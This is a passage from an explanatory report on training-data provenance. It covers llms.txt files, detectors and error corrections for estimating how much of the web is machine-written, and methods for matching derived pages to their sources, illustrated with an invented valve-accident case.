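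The remaining files, on about 1,100 domains, received some 22,000 requests, 96% of them from bots. Named AI bots made 19.5% of all requests: 10.5% came from agents and the services that support them, 5.3% from training crawlers, 2.5% from assistants fetching pages for a user, and 1.1% from AI search. No AI bot requested an llms.txt file that did not exist, which suggests they follow links to the file rather than guess its address.

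Agents made about twice as many requests as training crawlers, which is consistent with Howard's view that the file is used mainly at inference. But the figures do not show that a model used what the bots fetched, and they predate version 2, which introduced the link relations to make the files easier to find. *Changes* describes coding agents as reliable users of llms.txt, but Linehan did not test whether requests were more common for software documentation.

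llms.txt files can enter training data even if few training crawlers request them. Common Crawl's archive is a starting point for corpora such as Ai2's, and its July snapshot holds more than half a million of these files. Together they contain about 5.4 billion tokens, which is 0.03% of the number JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained on. Quality filters would probably remove many of the bare link lists, but each file that survives adds another copy of a site's description of itself to the corpus.

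### When llms.txt and robots.txt disagree

Some publishers also use llms.txt to describe their policy on crawlers. Common Crawl found 32 files with a statement that the site denied access to CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. It checked those sites' robots.txt files on 17 August 2026. One server refused the request. None of the other 31 sites blocked CCBot entirely, although eleven kept it out of a few paths.

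On one of these sites, proform.com, a section of llms.txt on the status of robots.txt "as of June 2026" listed CCBot as blocked. The actual robots.txt did not mention CCBot, and its rule for all crawlers allowed access to the whole site. Common Crawl concluded that the description no longer matched the policy. The description might also have been wrong from the start, and a copy of robots.txt from June could show whether it was.

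The site's robots.txt is the primary record of its crawler policy, and llms.txt is commentary on that policy. Both files came from the same site, so a pipeline that accepted every statement on an official domain would have accepted the incorrect one in llms.txt. The date in llms.txt still helps readers identify which version of robots.txt to check.

Robots.txt can have the same problem when it differs from the rules a server enforces. Cloudflare's *Say it once* warns that some crawlers use such a mismatch as a reason to disregard the stated preferences. Cloudflare now offers a tool meant to keep the two consistent. Automatic generation could similarly help llms.txt if the software updates the file whenever the underlying pages change. A templated file may therefore be more accurate than one that someone wrote carefully by hand and then forgot.

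### A possible llms.txt for the valve case

In the invented valve case, suppose a local news site hosts a copy of the investigators' report, one of the original interviews and two of the eighteen derived pages. It could publish this invented file:

```markdown
# Example Valley News: valve accident

> Documents about a valve failure at a chemical plant.

The summaries contain no tests or observations of their own.

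## Records

- [Investigators' report, version 1](https://example.com/report.md): Tests of twelve valves from one batch.
- [Interview with a valve fitter](https://example.com/interview.md): Original interview. The introduction retells the report.

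## Machine-written summaries

- [The report in brief](https://example.com/brief.md): Written by ExampleModel 2 from version 1 of the report.
- [Questions and answers](https://example.com/questions.md): Written by ExampleModel 2 from "The report in brief".
```

The file follows the specification, but the specification doesn't define these two headings, which are only a possible use of the format. A model could probably understand them in context, but a simple program could not rely on them across the web, because "Records" on a music shop's site would probably link to albums.

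A pipeline could use the file to decide what to check. It could fetch the report and compare both summaries with it, starting with the questions and answers because they are two steps away from the report. If the investigators withdrew the report, the pipeline could also use the notes, like `isBasedOn`, to find the pages that depend on it.

The "Machine-written summaries" heading deserves more trust than the "Records" heading, because publishers have little reason to pass off original work as a machine's summary but may want a summary to look like a record. Suppose, for illustration, that publishers list 30% of their machine-written summaries and 1% of their records under "Machine-written summaries". A page's appearance under that heading then gives a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of its being a summary. If they list 90% of their records and 30% of their summaries under "Records", that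 heading gives a ratio of only 3 in favour of a page being a record.

The pipeline could not use the file to confirm that the report is genuine or that the model worked from version 1. It could compare the report with a copy on the investigators' own site, but it might be impossible to check which version the model used without the publisher's logs. The pipeline also could not assume that the list is complete. The file omits the other sixteen derived pages, which are on other sites, and the news site's editor may not know about them.

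The llms.txt file adds no evidence about the valves, so a pipeline could keep the file's labels with the pages they describe and leave the file out of the training text.

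## Detecting machine-written pages and estimating their share

Most web pages carry no provenance markup, and few pipelines have the keys needed to test for watermarks. A pipeline could still filter pages with a *detector*, a program that estimates from wording alone whether a text is machine-written. Researchers have used several detectors to estimate how much of the web is now machine-written.

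Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and *specificity* is the share of human-written texts it leaves unflagged. Most detectors produce a score, so the user has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more machine-written text but also wrongly flags more human-written text.

### How trained classifiers work

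A trained classifier learns from examples whose origin is known. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built one that is simple enough to follow by hand. For the British and Swedish parliaments, they took 1,400 texts each from before the era of chatbots. Gemini summarized every text, and then Gemini or GPT-5 mini wrote a new text from the summary. If a word appears *m* times in the machine-written texts and *h* times in the human-written ones, its starting weight is:

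(m − h) / (m + h)

A word that appears 30 times in the machine-written texts and 10 times in the human-written ones starts with a weight of 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To judge a new text, the program adds up the weights of its words and word pairs, plus a constant, and flags the text as machine-written if the total is zero or more. It labelled 95% of the British test paragraphs and 97% of the Swedish ones correctly.

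Detecting machine-written pages depends on many small clues. Pew Research Center found em dashes about twice as often on web pages in 2026 as in 2023, but many people use them too, so a single em dash is very weak evidence that a machine wrote the page.

Open Pangram, from the detection company Pangram, applies the same principle to patterns that nobody could list by hand. The company fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on human-written, model-edited and model-generated texts. The resulting detector scores text from 0 (fully human-written) to 1 (fully generated).

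### How perplexity ratios work

Binoculars, another widely used detector, needs no labelled examples. It uses *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the words that come next. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity because a similar model generated it.

Perplexity alone can mislead because an odd subject can raise it even in machine-written text, such as a chatbot's limerick about valve corrosion. Binoculars therefore divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity by the logarithm of its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under a related model at the same points in the text. An odd subject raises both numbers, so much of its effect cancels out. A low ratio suggests machine writing.

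Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the Binoculars detector on texts by GPT-4o in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. The texts had an average ratio of 0.745, and the detector flagged all of them. When the same texts were placed inside a web page's code, the average rose to 0.823 and the detector flagged 88.6%. A pipeline should therefore extract the text from a page before running Binoculars.

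### Error rates on real pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two detectors so that each wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark. They then ran the detectors on 1.3 million English pages that Common Crawl had copied before 2022, when almost no web text was machine-written. Both detectors made more mistakes on these pages than on the benchmark.

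| Human-written English pages | Wrongly flagged by Open Pangram | Wrongly flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .org | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Open Pangram did far worse on pages that combined English with another language, wrongly flagging 28.5% of them. Its mistakes also clustered on particular websites, which suggests that repeated template text triggered them.

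Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of recent web pages whose authorship is known. On a benchmark of English text from many models, Open Pangram caught 72.0% of the machine-written texts and Binoculars 72.7%. On essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars only 34%. On non-English texts, Open Pangram caught 36% and Binoculars 15%. Pangram's paid detector, Pangram 4, caught 71% of the same texts, so most of them were detectable.

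A test can also overstate a detector's sensitivity if it includes texts from the collection that supplied the detector's training examples. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram's sensitivity for fully generated English text was 90% with such texts included and 72.5% without them.

Classifiers also did better than Binoculars when *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve detectors in eight languages. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and penalised both missing machine-written texts and flagging human-written ones, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human-written texts. The best classifier averaged 91 and Binoculars 54. Adding noise such as missing letters or invisible characters lowered Binoculars' score to 36. A detector that gave every text the same label would score about 33 if half the texts were machine-written. However, the classifiers' accuracy dropped more sharply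 than that of the statistical methods on languages absent from the classifiers' training data.

### New models can escape old detectors

A classifier's machine-written training examples come from the models that existed when its developers built it. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested how newer models affect such classifiers. They rewrote 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT using 23 models that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. They trained classifiers on the rewrites and set the thresholds to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

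Classifiers trained on a model's own output typically caught 99.9% of its rewrites. Classifiers trained only on earlier models from the same company caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors in the study. The two exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%, although the same method had caught 99.2% for Llama 4, the previous Meta model in the study.

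Classifiers trained on the three newest OpenAI models also failed on the older GPT-4, catching at most 0.2% of its rewrites. This matters for a web crawl, which contains text from many generations of models. In general, the more two models differed in how often they used each word, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other. A team could therefore compare a new model's word frequencies with those of older models to decide whether to retest its detector.

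Training on rewrites from every model did not fully solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 classifiers and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. (If each classifier had wrongly flagged 1% of these abstracts, independently of the others, the combined rate would have been about 21%, or 1 − 0.99²³.) A single classifier trained on rewrites from all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

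Pangram 3.3.2, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. But the share of machine rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. It missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. Pangram retired this version at the end of September 2026.

Results for short scientific abstracts may not apply to ordinary web pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, found that Pangram missed 0.35% of articles by GPT-5 and 3.5% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 was relatively easy to detect in both this study and the study of abstracts, but neither shows how well Pangram detects web articles by Muse-Glimmer, which Graphite did not test.

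### A date before ChatGPT

The simplest test needs no detector. A pipeline can keep only pages from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

This test removes every record made after the cut-off. If the invented valve accident happened in 2026, it would remove the investigators' report and both original interviews along with the eighteen derived pages. It would also keep all human-written commentary from before the cut-off.

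The date is often missing or wrong. Pew Research Center warns that the minority of pages with a publication date in their code are not a random subset of the web. Publishers can backdate a page, and even a correct date may refer to a first version that a model has since rewritten. Models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 also wrote some web text before the cut-off, though Visokay and colleagues treat the amount as negligible.

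A page's crawl date is better evidence of its text's age than its publication date, because no later model can have changed a copy that Common Crawl made in 2021. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from crawls before 2022 as machine-written. Graphite relied on publication dates instead. It took 15,700 articles dated between January 2020 and November 2022 from Common Crawl's 2026 data, and detectors from three companies flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of them.

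Graphite counts all of these flags as errors, but some may be correct, because publishers could have rewritten the articles later or given them false dates. That could explain the gap between the two results, but the studies also used different pages and different versions of Pangram's detector.

### From the flagged share to the true share

A detector's mistakes mean that the share of pages it flags is not the share that is machine-written. Let *p* be the true share, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The detector correctly flags *ps* of all pages and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). The flagged share *f* is therefore:

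f = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Multiplying out the last term gives *f* = *ps* + (1 − *c*) − *p*(1 − *c*). Moving (1 − *c*) to the left and collecting the terms in *p* gives *f* + *c* − 1 = *p*(*s* + *c* − 1), and so:

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true share of machine-written pages by subtracting a detector's false positive rate from the share of pages it flags, then dividing by its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, so its false positive rate is 3%. If it flags 23.9% of pages, the true share is (0.239 − 0.03)/0.87, or 24%. The correction barely changes the figure because the missed pages and the wrongly flagged ones almost cancel out. If the detector flags 3.9% of pages, the true share is only 1%, because most of the flags are mistakes.

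The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the sensitivity were really 72%, a flagged share of 23.9% would mean a true share of 30%. An error in the specificity matters most when machine-written pages are rare. If the detector flagged 2% of pages, the formula would give a negative share, which would indicate that the real specificity on those pages is above 97%. When *s* + *c* equals 1, the detector is no better than chance and the formula fails.

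### A quarter of crawled pages

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate form of this correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated separate error rates for different kinds of page and included the uncertainty about those rates in the results. Because they had oversampled rare kinds of site, they reweighted the results to match each whole crawl.

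An estimated 23.6% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate covers only pages with at least 500 characters of main text and excludes sites that block crawlers or require a login.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share |
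|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |

A site is central if many other sites link to it, especially central ones. The most central group includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, but also WordPress.org and Wix. The least central group includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explain little of the gap between central and peripheral sites.

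The overall level is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. When a detector flags more pages than before, either more pages are machine-written or the detector is making more mistakes on human-written ones. Visokay and colleagues assumed that each detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and other versions of their model with that assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. In a pilot on part of the data, they instead let the specificity drift gradually, and the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%. The pilot data fitted both assumptions about equally well. The ranking of the sites is more certain. In all 15 full versions of the model that allowed for a one-off change in the detectors and a trend over time, .gov and .edu had the lowest shares, and the most central sites had lower shares than peripheral ones.

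### Why published estimates run from 10% to 50%

Other researchers have reported very different figures, mostly because they counted different pages.

| Study | Pages counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
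| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages | By mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

A crawl contains many pages from before ChatGPT's release, which lower the machine-written share of the whole crawl. If none of these older pages were machine-written and the dated pages were typical, Pew's two figures would imply that pages from after the release make up about 29% of the crawl (0.10/0.35). A developer who trains on a whole crawl needs the figure for all pages, while one who adds only recent pages to an existing corpus needs the figure for new pages.

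Graphite counted an even narrower group, including only pages that had article markup and a date and that its own program classified as articles or lists. These criteria would exclude shop pages and most government notices. Graphite also found that the machine-written share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025. If the share of new pages is constant, the share of all pages should keep rising, but more slowly each year. Visokay and colleagues found that it was rising faster, so the machine-written share of other kinds of pages may be catching up with that of articles, or publishers may be replacing old pages more quickly. A change in the detectors' accuracy could also produce this pattern.

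The estimates differ most for English pages, where Pew found that 10% were machine-written and Visokay and colleagues found 33%. Pew did not correct for detector errors. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which implies a specificity of about 99%. If the detector's sensitivity was 72%, as in the benchmark test of Open Pangram, the corrected figure would be about 13%. Pew also included pages with little text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their version of the detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of all English pages if they had counted pages the same way. This explains much of the gap, but their figure is still higher than Pew's.

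The matching 35% figures from Pew and Dolezal et al. only partly confirm each other, because both used detectors from Pangram, which may share mistakes. Pew's figure also covers everything dated since November 2022, while Dolezal et al.'s covers only pages that were new in 2025. Graphite averaged results from three companies' detectors, so its estimate depends less on any one of them.

### Whether the web has become less accurate

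Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether factual errors became more common as machine-written text spread. GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five checkable claims from each web page. Fifty people then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or impossible to settle. The researchers compared the share of refuted claims each month with the amount of machine-written text that month.

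Months with more machine-written text had slightly fewer refuted claims, but the correlation (−0.19) was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In a survey for the same study, about three quarters of US adults said they were encountering false information more often as AI content spread.

The result counts against a large rise in plainly false claims, but it cannot rule out a small one. With 33 monthly samples, only a correlation stronger than about 0.34 would have been significant. The study also compared months with each other rather than machine-written pages with human-written ones. A fact-checker may also be unable to refute a claim that is broader than its source, which was the most common fault in the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee examined.

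Pages that the detector flagged were more similar to one another in meaning and scored much higher for positive tone. The difference in tone resembles the drift towards cheerful text in the rewriting experiments by Perez and colleagues. The number of outgoing links per 1,000 words did not fall significantly, so there is no sign so far that machine-written text has made web pages harder to trace to their sources.

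### Why a filter is riskiest where records are most common

A pipeline that deletes pages needs to know how many of its flags are correct, and this depends on how common machine-written pages are on the site. The detector with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity does slightly better than Open Pangram did in most of the tests above. On 10,000 pages, it would give these results:

| True share | Machine-written pages flagged | Human-written pages flagged | Flags that are correct |
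|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2,160 | 228 | 90% |
| 12% | 1,080 | 264 | 80% |
| 6% | 540 | 282 | 66% |
| 1% | 90 | 297 | 23% |

A flag has the same likelihood ratio in every row, 0.9/0.03 or 30. But when only 1% of pages are machine-written, the odds that a page is machine-written are 1 to 99 before the flag and 30 to 99 after it, so a flagged page is still more likely to be human-written.

The lower rows matter most for government and university sites, which publish rulings, statistics and datasets. Visokay and colleagues estimated the machine-written share on .gov sites at 5.8%, while Pew flagged about 1% of .gov pages. At these rates, between about a third and three quarters of the deleted pages would be human-written.

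The filter would delete 3% of human-written pages on any site, but on a .gov site it would remove far less machine-written text. The human-written pages it deletes there can also be harder to replace. In the invented valve case, deleting one of the eighteen derived pages leaves seventeen similar ones, but the investigators' report may exist in only one place. Because Open Pangram's mistakes cluster by site, a filter could also delete much of one agency's archive and little of another's.

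A detector with very few false flags largely avoids this problem. Pangram 4 caught about 87% of machine-written texts on the English benchmark and falsely flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages. At those rates, about 99% of its flags would be correct even if only 1% of pages were machine-written. But Pangram charges by the word, which would be expensive for billions of pages. The results for version 3.3.2 also show that a detector with very few false flags can still miss most of a new model's output.

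An easier way to avoid false flags is to count a page as machine-written only when Open Pangram and Binoculars both flag it. This rule flagged only 0.3% of English pages from before 2022, about what we would expect if the two detectors' mistakes on human-written text were independent. In recent crawls, however, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the rule would miss most machine-written pages.

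A pipeline could also keep flagged pages with their scores, then apply a stricter threshold to .gov sites or check whether a page is a record before deleting it.

### What a detector cannot identify

Even a perfect detector would show only whether a person or a language model wrote a text, not whether the text is a primary record. A minister's statement to parliament, for example, is a primary record even if a model wrote it. Suvanto and colleagues flagged 2.1% of ministers' written statements to the UK Parliament in the first four months of 2026, and 6.5% of motions by members of the Swedish parliament in the 2025–26 session. In the earliest period they tested, before ChatGPT, their detector flagged just one text in each country. None of the recent texts disclosed the use of a language model.

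If the flags are correct, a filter would delete these primary records of what a minister told Parliament or what a member proposed, but keep a journalist's article about them.

Many texts also have no single author. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a person may use AI to outline, draft or edit an article, which makes it harder for these studies to classify the article as human-written or machine-written. What counts as machine-written then depends partly on the detector. For example, if an engineer has a model rewrite inspection notes, Open Pangram is more likely than Binoculars to flag them.

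For the same reason, none of the estimates measures how much of the web is commentary. If 24% of pages contain machine-written text, the other 76% still include human-written explainers, news stories and encyclopedia articles. To estimate that share, researchers would have to sample pages and trace where their claims came from.

Suppose that in the invented valve case, people wrote ten of the eighteen derived pages and models wrote the other eight. Suppose also that the investigators had a model rewrite their report for clarity. A perfect detector would flag the eight pages and the report. A filter that deleted them would leave two original interviews and ten retellings of the report, but not the report itself.

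## Matching summaries to their sources and deciding what to keep

A detector estimates who or what wrote a page, but to count the invented valve report only once, a pipeline also has to work out which pages came from it. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that embed an identifier in a text before anyone uses it from methods that infer the text's source afterwards. Few web pages carry such identifiers, so a pipeline mostly has to infer the source. It can run the checks that take little compute on every page and save the more demanding ones for likely matches.

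### Links and shared identifiers

The easiest way to match a summary to its source is to find an explicit reference from one document to the other. A pipeline can collect web addresses, court docket numbers, report numbers and any `isBasedOn` markup, then group documents that share any of these. It has to collect them before extracting the text, because extraction removes most links.

This step misses every page that names no source. It can also group pages that don't belong together, since a link shows only that a page mentions the report. For example, an engineer's criticism of the valve tests would link to the same report as a summary of the tests.

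### Near-duplicate hashing

The next step is to find shared wording. A program cuts each text into overlapping runs of, for example, five words. The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. Comparing every run on billions of pages would take too long, so many pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash. It gives each run a random-looking number and keeps only the lowest number from each text. The probability that two texts have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so a program can estimate the similarity by repeating this with a hundred or so different numberings and calculating the share that match.

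Hashing finds reposts and lightly edited copies, but it soon misses copies as their wording changes further. If a writer replaces one word in five at random, each five-word run has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of staying intact. The Jaccard similarity of the two texts then falls to about 0.2, well below the threshold of around 0.8 that pipelines often use.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded versions of problems from two programming tests, CodeForces and MBPP. MinHash with a threshold of 0.8, combined with a search for shared 13-word runs, removed 0.09% of the CodeForces duplicates they had found and practically none of the MBPP ones. Together, all the methods they tried removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones. They counted two problems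 as duplicates if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, so some pairs may have been written independently. The figures therefore measure how much shared content hashing misses, which is not quite the same as how many derived texts it misses.

The missed copies can still affect a model. Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on half of a set of reasoning puzzles, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points whether they used the original puzzles or reworded ones.

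### Embedding search

A pipeline can find reworded text by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. In the Olmo 3 search, 60% to 85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. The rest were only similar, so each match needs another check.

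*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test from PAN, a series of competitions on analysing texts. Language models merged two to four scientific papers into a new one, and competitors had to find the originals among 100,000 articles. The table shows how many of the true sources each method ranked in its top ten.

| Method | Sources found |
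|---|---|
| Matching numbers only | 17.0% |
| Embeddings | 44.5% |
| Word matching, whole documents | 57.7% |
| Word matching, paragraph by paragraph | 63.0% |
| Words and embeddings, sentence by sentence | 85.4% |

Word matching here means BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight. It did better than embeddings alone, probably because heavy paraphrasing often leaves technical terms unchanged. The winning team tried passages of different lengths, and single sentences worked best. A sentence usually draws on one source, while an embedding of a whole merged paper blends all of its sources.

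The models merged the papers in a chain, so they rewrote text from the first two more than text from the last. Most systems often found the last of the three sources but missed both earlier ones, although the winning system did not show this pattern. Given a valve page based on a news story, a pipeline could similarly find the story but miss the report behind it.

These results may be better than a pipeline would get on the open web, because the organizers chose generated papers that still had recoverable traces of their sources. Even so, every system failed on one paper, because no matching method can recover a source that left no trace in the text. The paper was about digital health tools, while its supposed sources were about turning stories into video and about a type of image-recognition model.

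### Sentence-by-sentence entailment

Once a pipeline has a few candidate sources, it can use a model to check whether each one *entails* the sentences on the page, meaning that a sentence must be true if the source is. The valve report entails "investigators tested twelve valves", but not "the manufacturer's valves are defective", even if the writer got that claim by misreading the report. It also does not entail a worker's memory of leaks, which came from an interview.

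Entailment checks miss distorted summaries, where the link to the source matters most. If a page has nine supported sentences and one unsupported one, a pipeline should treat it as probably derived, then check the unsupported sentence for an error or a second source. Comparing paragraphs one to one is not enough. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) points out that a derived paragraph can merge several source paragraphs, and that one source paragraph can be spread over several derived ones.

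A candidate can also entail a sentence without being its source. If a second laboratory tested the same valves independently, its report might support every sentence in a summary of the first laboratory's report.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, test dependence more directly by measuring how much easier a text is to predict when a language model has the candidate source in its prompt. For a page *P* and a source *S*, the gain is:

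gain = log [ p(P given S) / p(P) ]

The program adds up this gain word by word. Suppose the model gives the valve number "417" a probability of 0.001 without the report and 0.5 with it. The number is 500 times as probable with the report, so it adds log 500 to the total. A common phrase such as "according to investigators" adds almost nothing, because the model could have predicted it without the report.

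To check that the gain came from reused content, Guo and colleagues replaced parts of the sources with unrelated news text. The gain for copied passages fell as they removed more of the real source, while the gain for newly written passages stayed near zero.

On pairs from PAN's 2025 task, the method caught 97% of the real cases of reuse, and 92% of its flags were correct. About 70% of the benchmark's pairs were real cases. If the test portion had the same mix, the method wrongly flagged about 20% of the other pairs. That rate would be far too high for a web search where nearly all pairs are unrelated. But on pairs of news articles about the same event, a version calibrated for the task flagged only 0.125%. The error rate evidently depends on the kind of pair, so anyone building a pipeline would have to measure it on their own documents.

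### Dates

None of these steps reliably shows which text came first. That includes the prediction gain, even though the program calculates it from source to page. For an ideal model, the total gain would be the same in both directions, because each equals the logarithm of the probability of the two texts occurring together divided by the product of their separate probabilities.

Crawl dates are better for ruling out that a page was derived from a source than for proving it, because they show only the latest date the page could have gone online. Suppose Common Crawl copied a page about a valve on 3 March and the investigators published their report on 10 March. The page cannot come from the published report, though its author may have seen a draft. A copy made in April would leave the order uncertain, because the page could have gone online in February.

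A pipeline should also save the earliest crawl date before it removes duplicates, because Ai2's method of keeping the latest copy would otherwise make an old record look newer than its summaries. Even correct dates cannot show whether a derived page came from the report or from another derived page, but mistakes shared between pages can help determine this.

### Finding the document behind an answer

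A chatbot's answer may contain only one fact from a long document, which makes its source especially hard to find. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test for this case, FakeWiki, from 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles that language models wrote about people, places and things that do not exist. A model that knows one of these facts must have learned it from the test's documents.

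Li and colleagues trained nine small models on the articles and several kinds of variant. Some variants were paraphrases or new texts built around the same facts. Others, called anti-documents, were decoys that kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. The models answered five short questions per article, and each matching method ranked the documents by how likely they were to support an answer.

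The table shows how often a correct document appeared in the top ten. "Best existing method" is the best of eleven search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a measure of whether a document shifts the model's internal state towards the answer. The trained ranker learned from labelled examples, including decoys.

| Form of the question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
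|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by filler | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| With many words swapped | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

MinHash almost never succeeded. For the two models with eight billion parameters, it found a correct document at most 0.1% of the time.

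The trained ranker is clearly better, but most web pipelines could not use it as it stands. It needs examples with known sources, and it uses the internal states of the model that wrote the answer, which are rarely available for a web page. A top-ten score also counts the true source as found even when a decoy ranks above it.

FakeWiki also leaves out the hardest part of the valve problem. It counts a paraphrase as a correct result, so a method can score well by finding any document that contains the fact. With the same scoring in the valve case, a method could get credit for returning one of the eighteen derived pages without ever finding the report.

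### What to record about each document

The results of matching are useful only if the pipeline stores them with the text. Five fields cover most of what later steps need.

| Field | Value for an invented page | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | Valve report, version 1 | A link, markup or matching |
| Kind of derivation | Summary | Markup or a model's judgement |
| Generator | ExampleModel 2 | The publisher's disclosure |
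| Date | First crawled 14 March 2026 | The crawl archive |
| Confidence | 0.8 | Tests of the matching steps |

A page can have several sources, so the pipeline should store the source, the kind of derivation and the confidence separately for each one. For example, one of the valve interview pages would have both an original interview and the report as sources.

A pipeline can lose these details at the start if it works from the crawl archive's text-only WET files. After extraction, it can keep them in a separate column beside the text. The dataset *Ultra FineWeb L1* has such a column, with each page's web address, archive record number, crawl date and archive file. The column identifies the page but not the document its claims came from, so a pipeline would have to add that itself.

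During training, the model normally receives only the text, not the column. The developer can include a field by writing it into the document. The developer also has to keep the dataset, because the finished parameters do not link back to it.

### Four ways to treat a derived page

A developer who has found the eighteen derived pages can remove them, give them less weight, keep them with a label, or use them to find the report and train on the report itself. Removal is simple and stops the repetition. But if the report has gone offline, removal also discards the only surviving evidence, and a matching error could delete an original interview.

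Giving the pages less weight is easier to correct later. Suppose the eighteen derived pages share one unit of weight, so that each counts for 1/18, while the report and the two interview pages keep one unit each. The total is then four units, and the report's share rises from 1/21 to 1/4. A developer could do this by including each derived page in only one of every eighteen passes through the data.

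| Treatment of the eighteen pages | Total weight | Report's share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all, with or without labels | 21 | 4.8% |
| Let them share one unit | 4 | 25% |
| Remove them | 3 | 33% |

With the shared unit, the investigation still counts twice, once through the report and once through the pages about it, but its share falls from 19 of 21 documents, or 90%, to half. Putting the report in the same unit would reduce that share to a third, equal to that of each interview page, but would also give less weight to the one document that contains the test results.

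Uncertain matches quickly weaken the correction. If the pipeline is only 80% confident that a page is derived, a reasonable weight for that page is 0.8 × 1/18 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.24. The eighteen pages then have a total weight of 4.4 against the report's 1, so the report's share is only about 18.5%. Improving the matching would help the report more than refining the weighting formula.

Document weights are also crude because training works on tokens. If the report has 12,000 words and each of the twenty pages has 500, the report already makes up 55% of the words. But the sentence "the batch was defective" may still occur once in the report and once on each derived page. A developer worried about a particular claim should therefore check how often it occurs as well as how long the documents are.

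Labeling keeps all the text and lets a developer change how to treat it later, but it does not reduce the repetition. Its benefit depends on whether the model learns to use the labels.

Fetching the record is the best choice when possible. If a derived page links to a missing report, the pipeline can use the link to look for the report, which contains the valve numbers and test method that the page left out. The report may be unavailable, though, or its publisher may have opted out of training. A developer who finds the report can still keep some of the derived pages at a low weight, because rewritten text has its own benefits.

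### Why developers produce derived text on purpose

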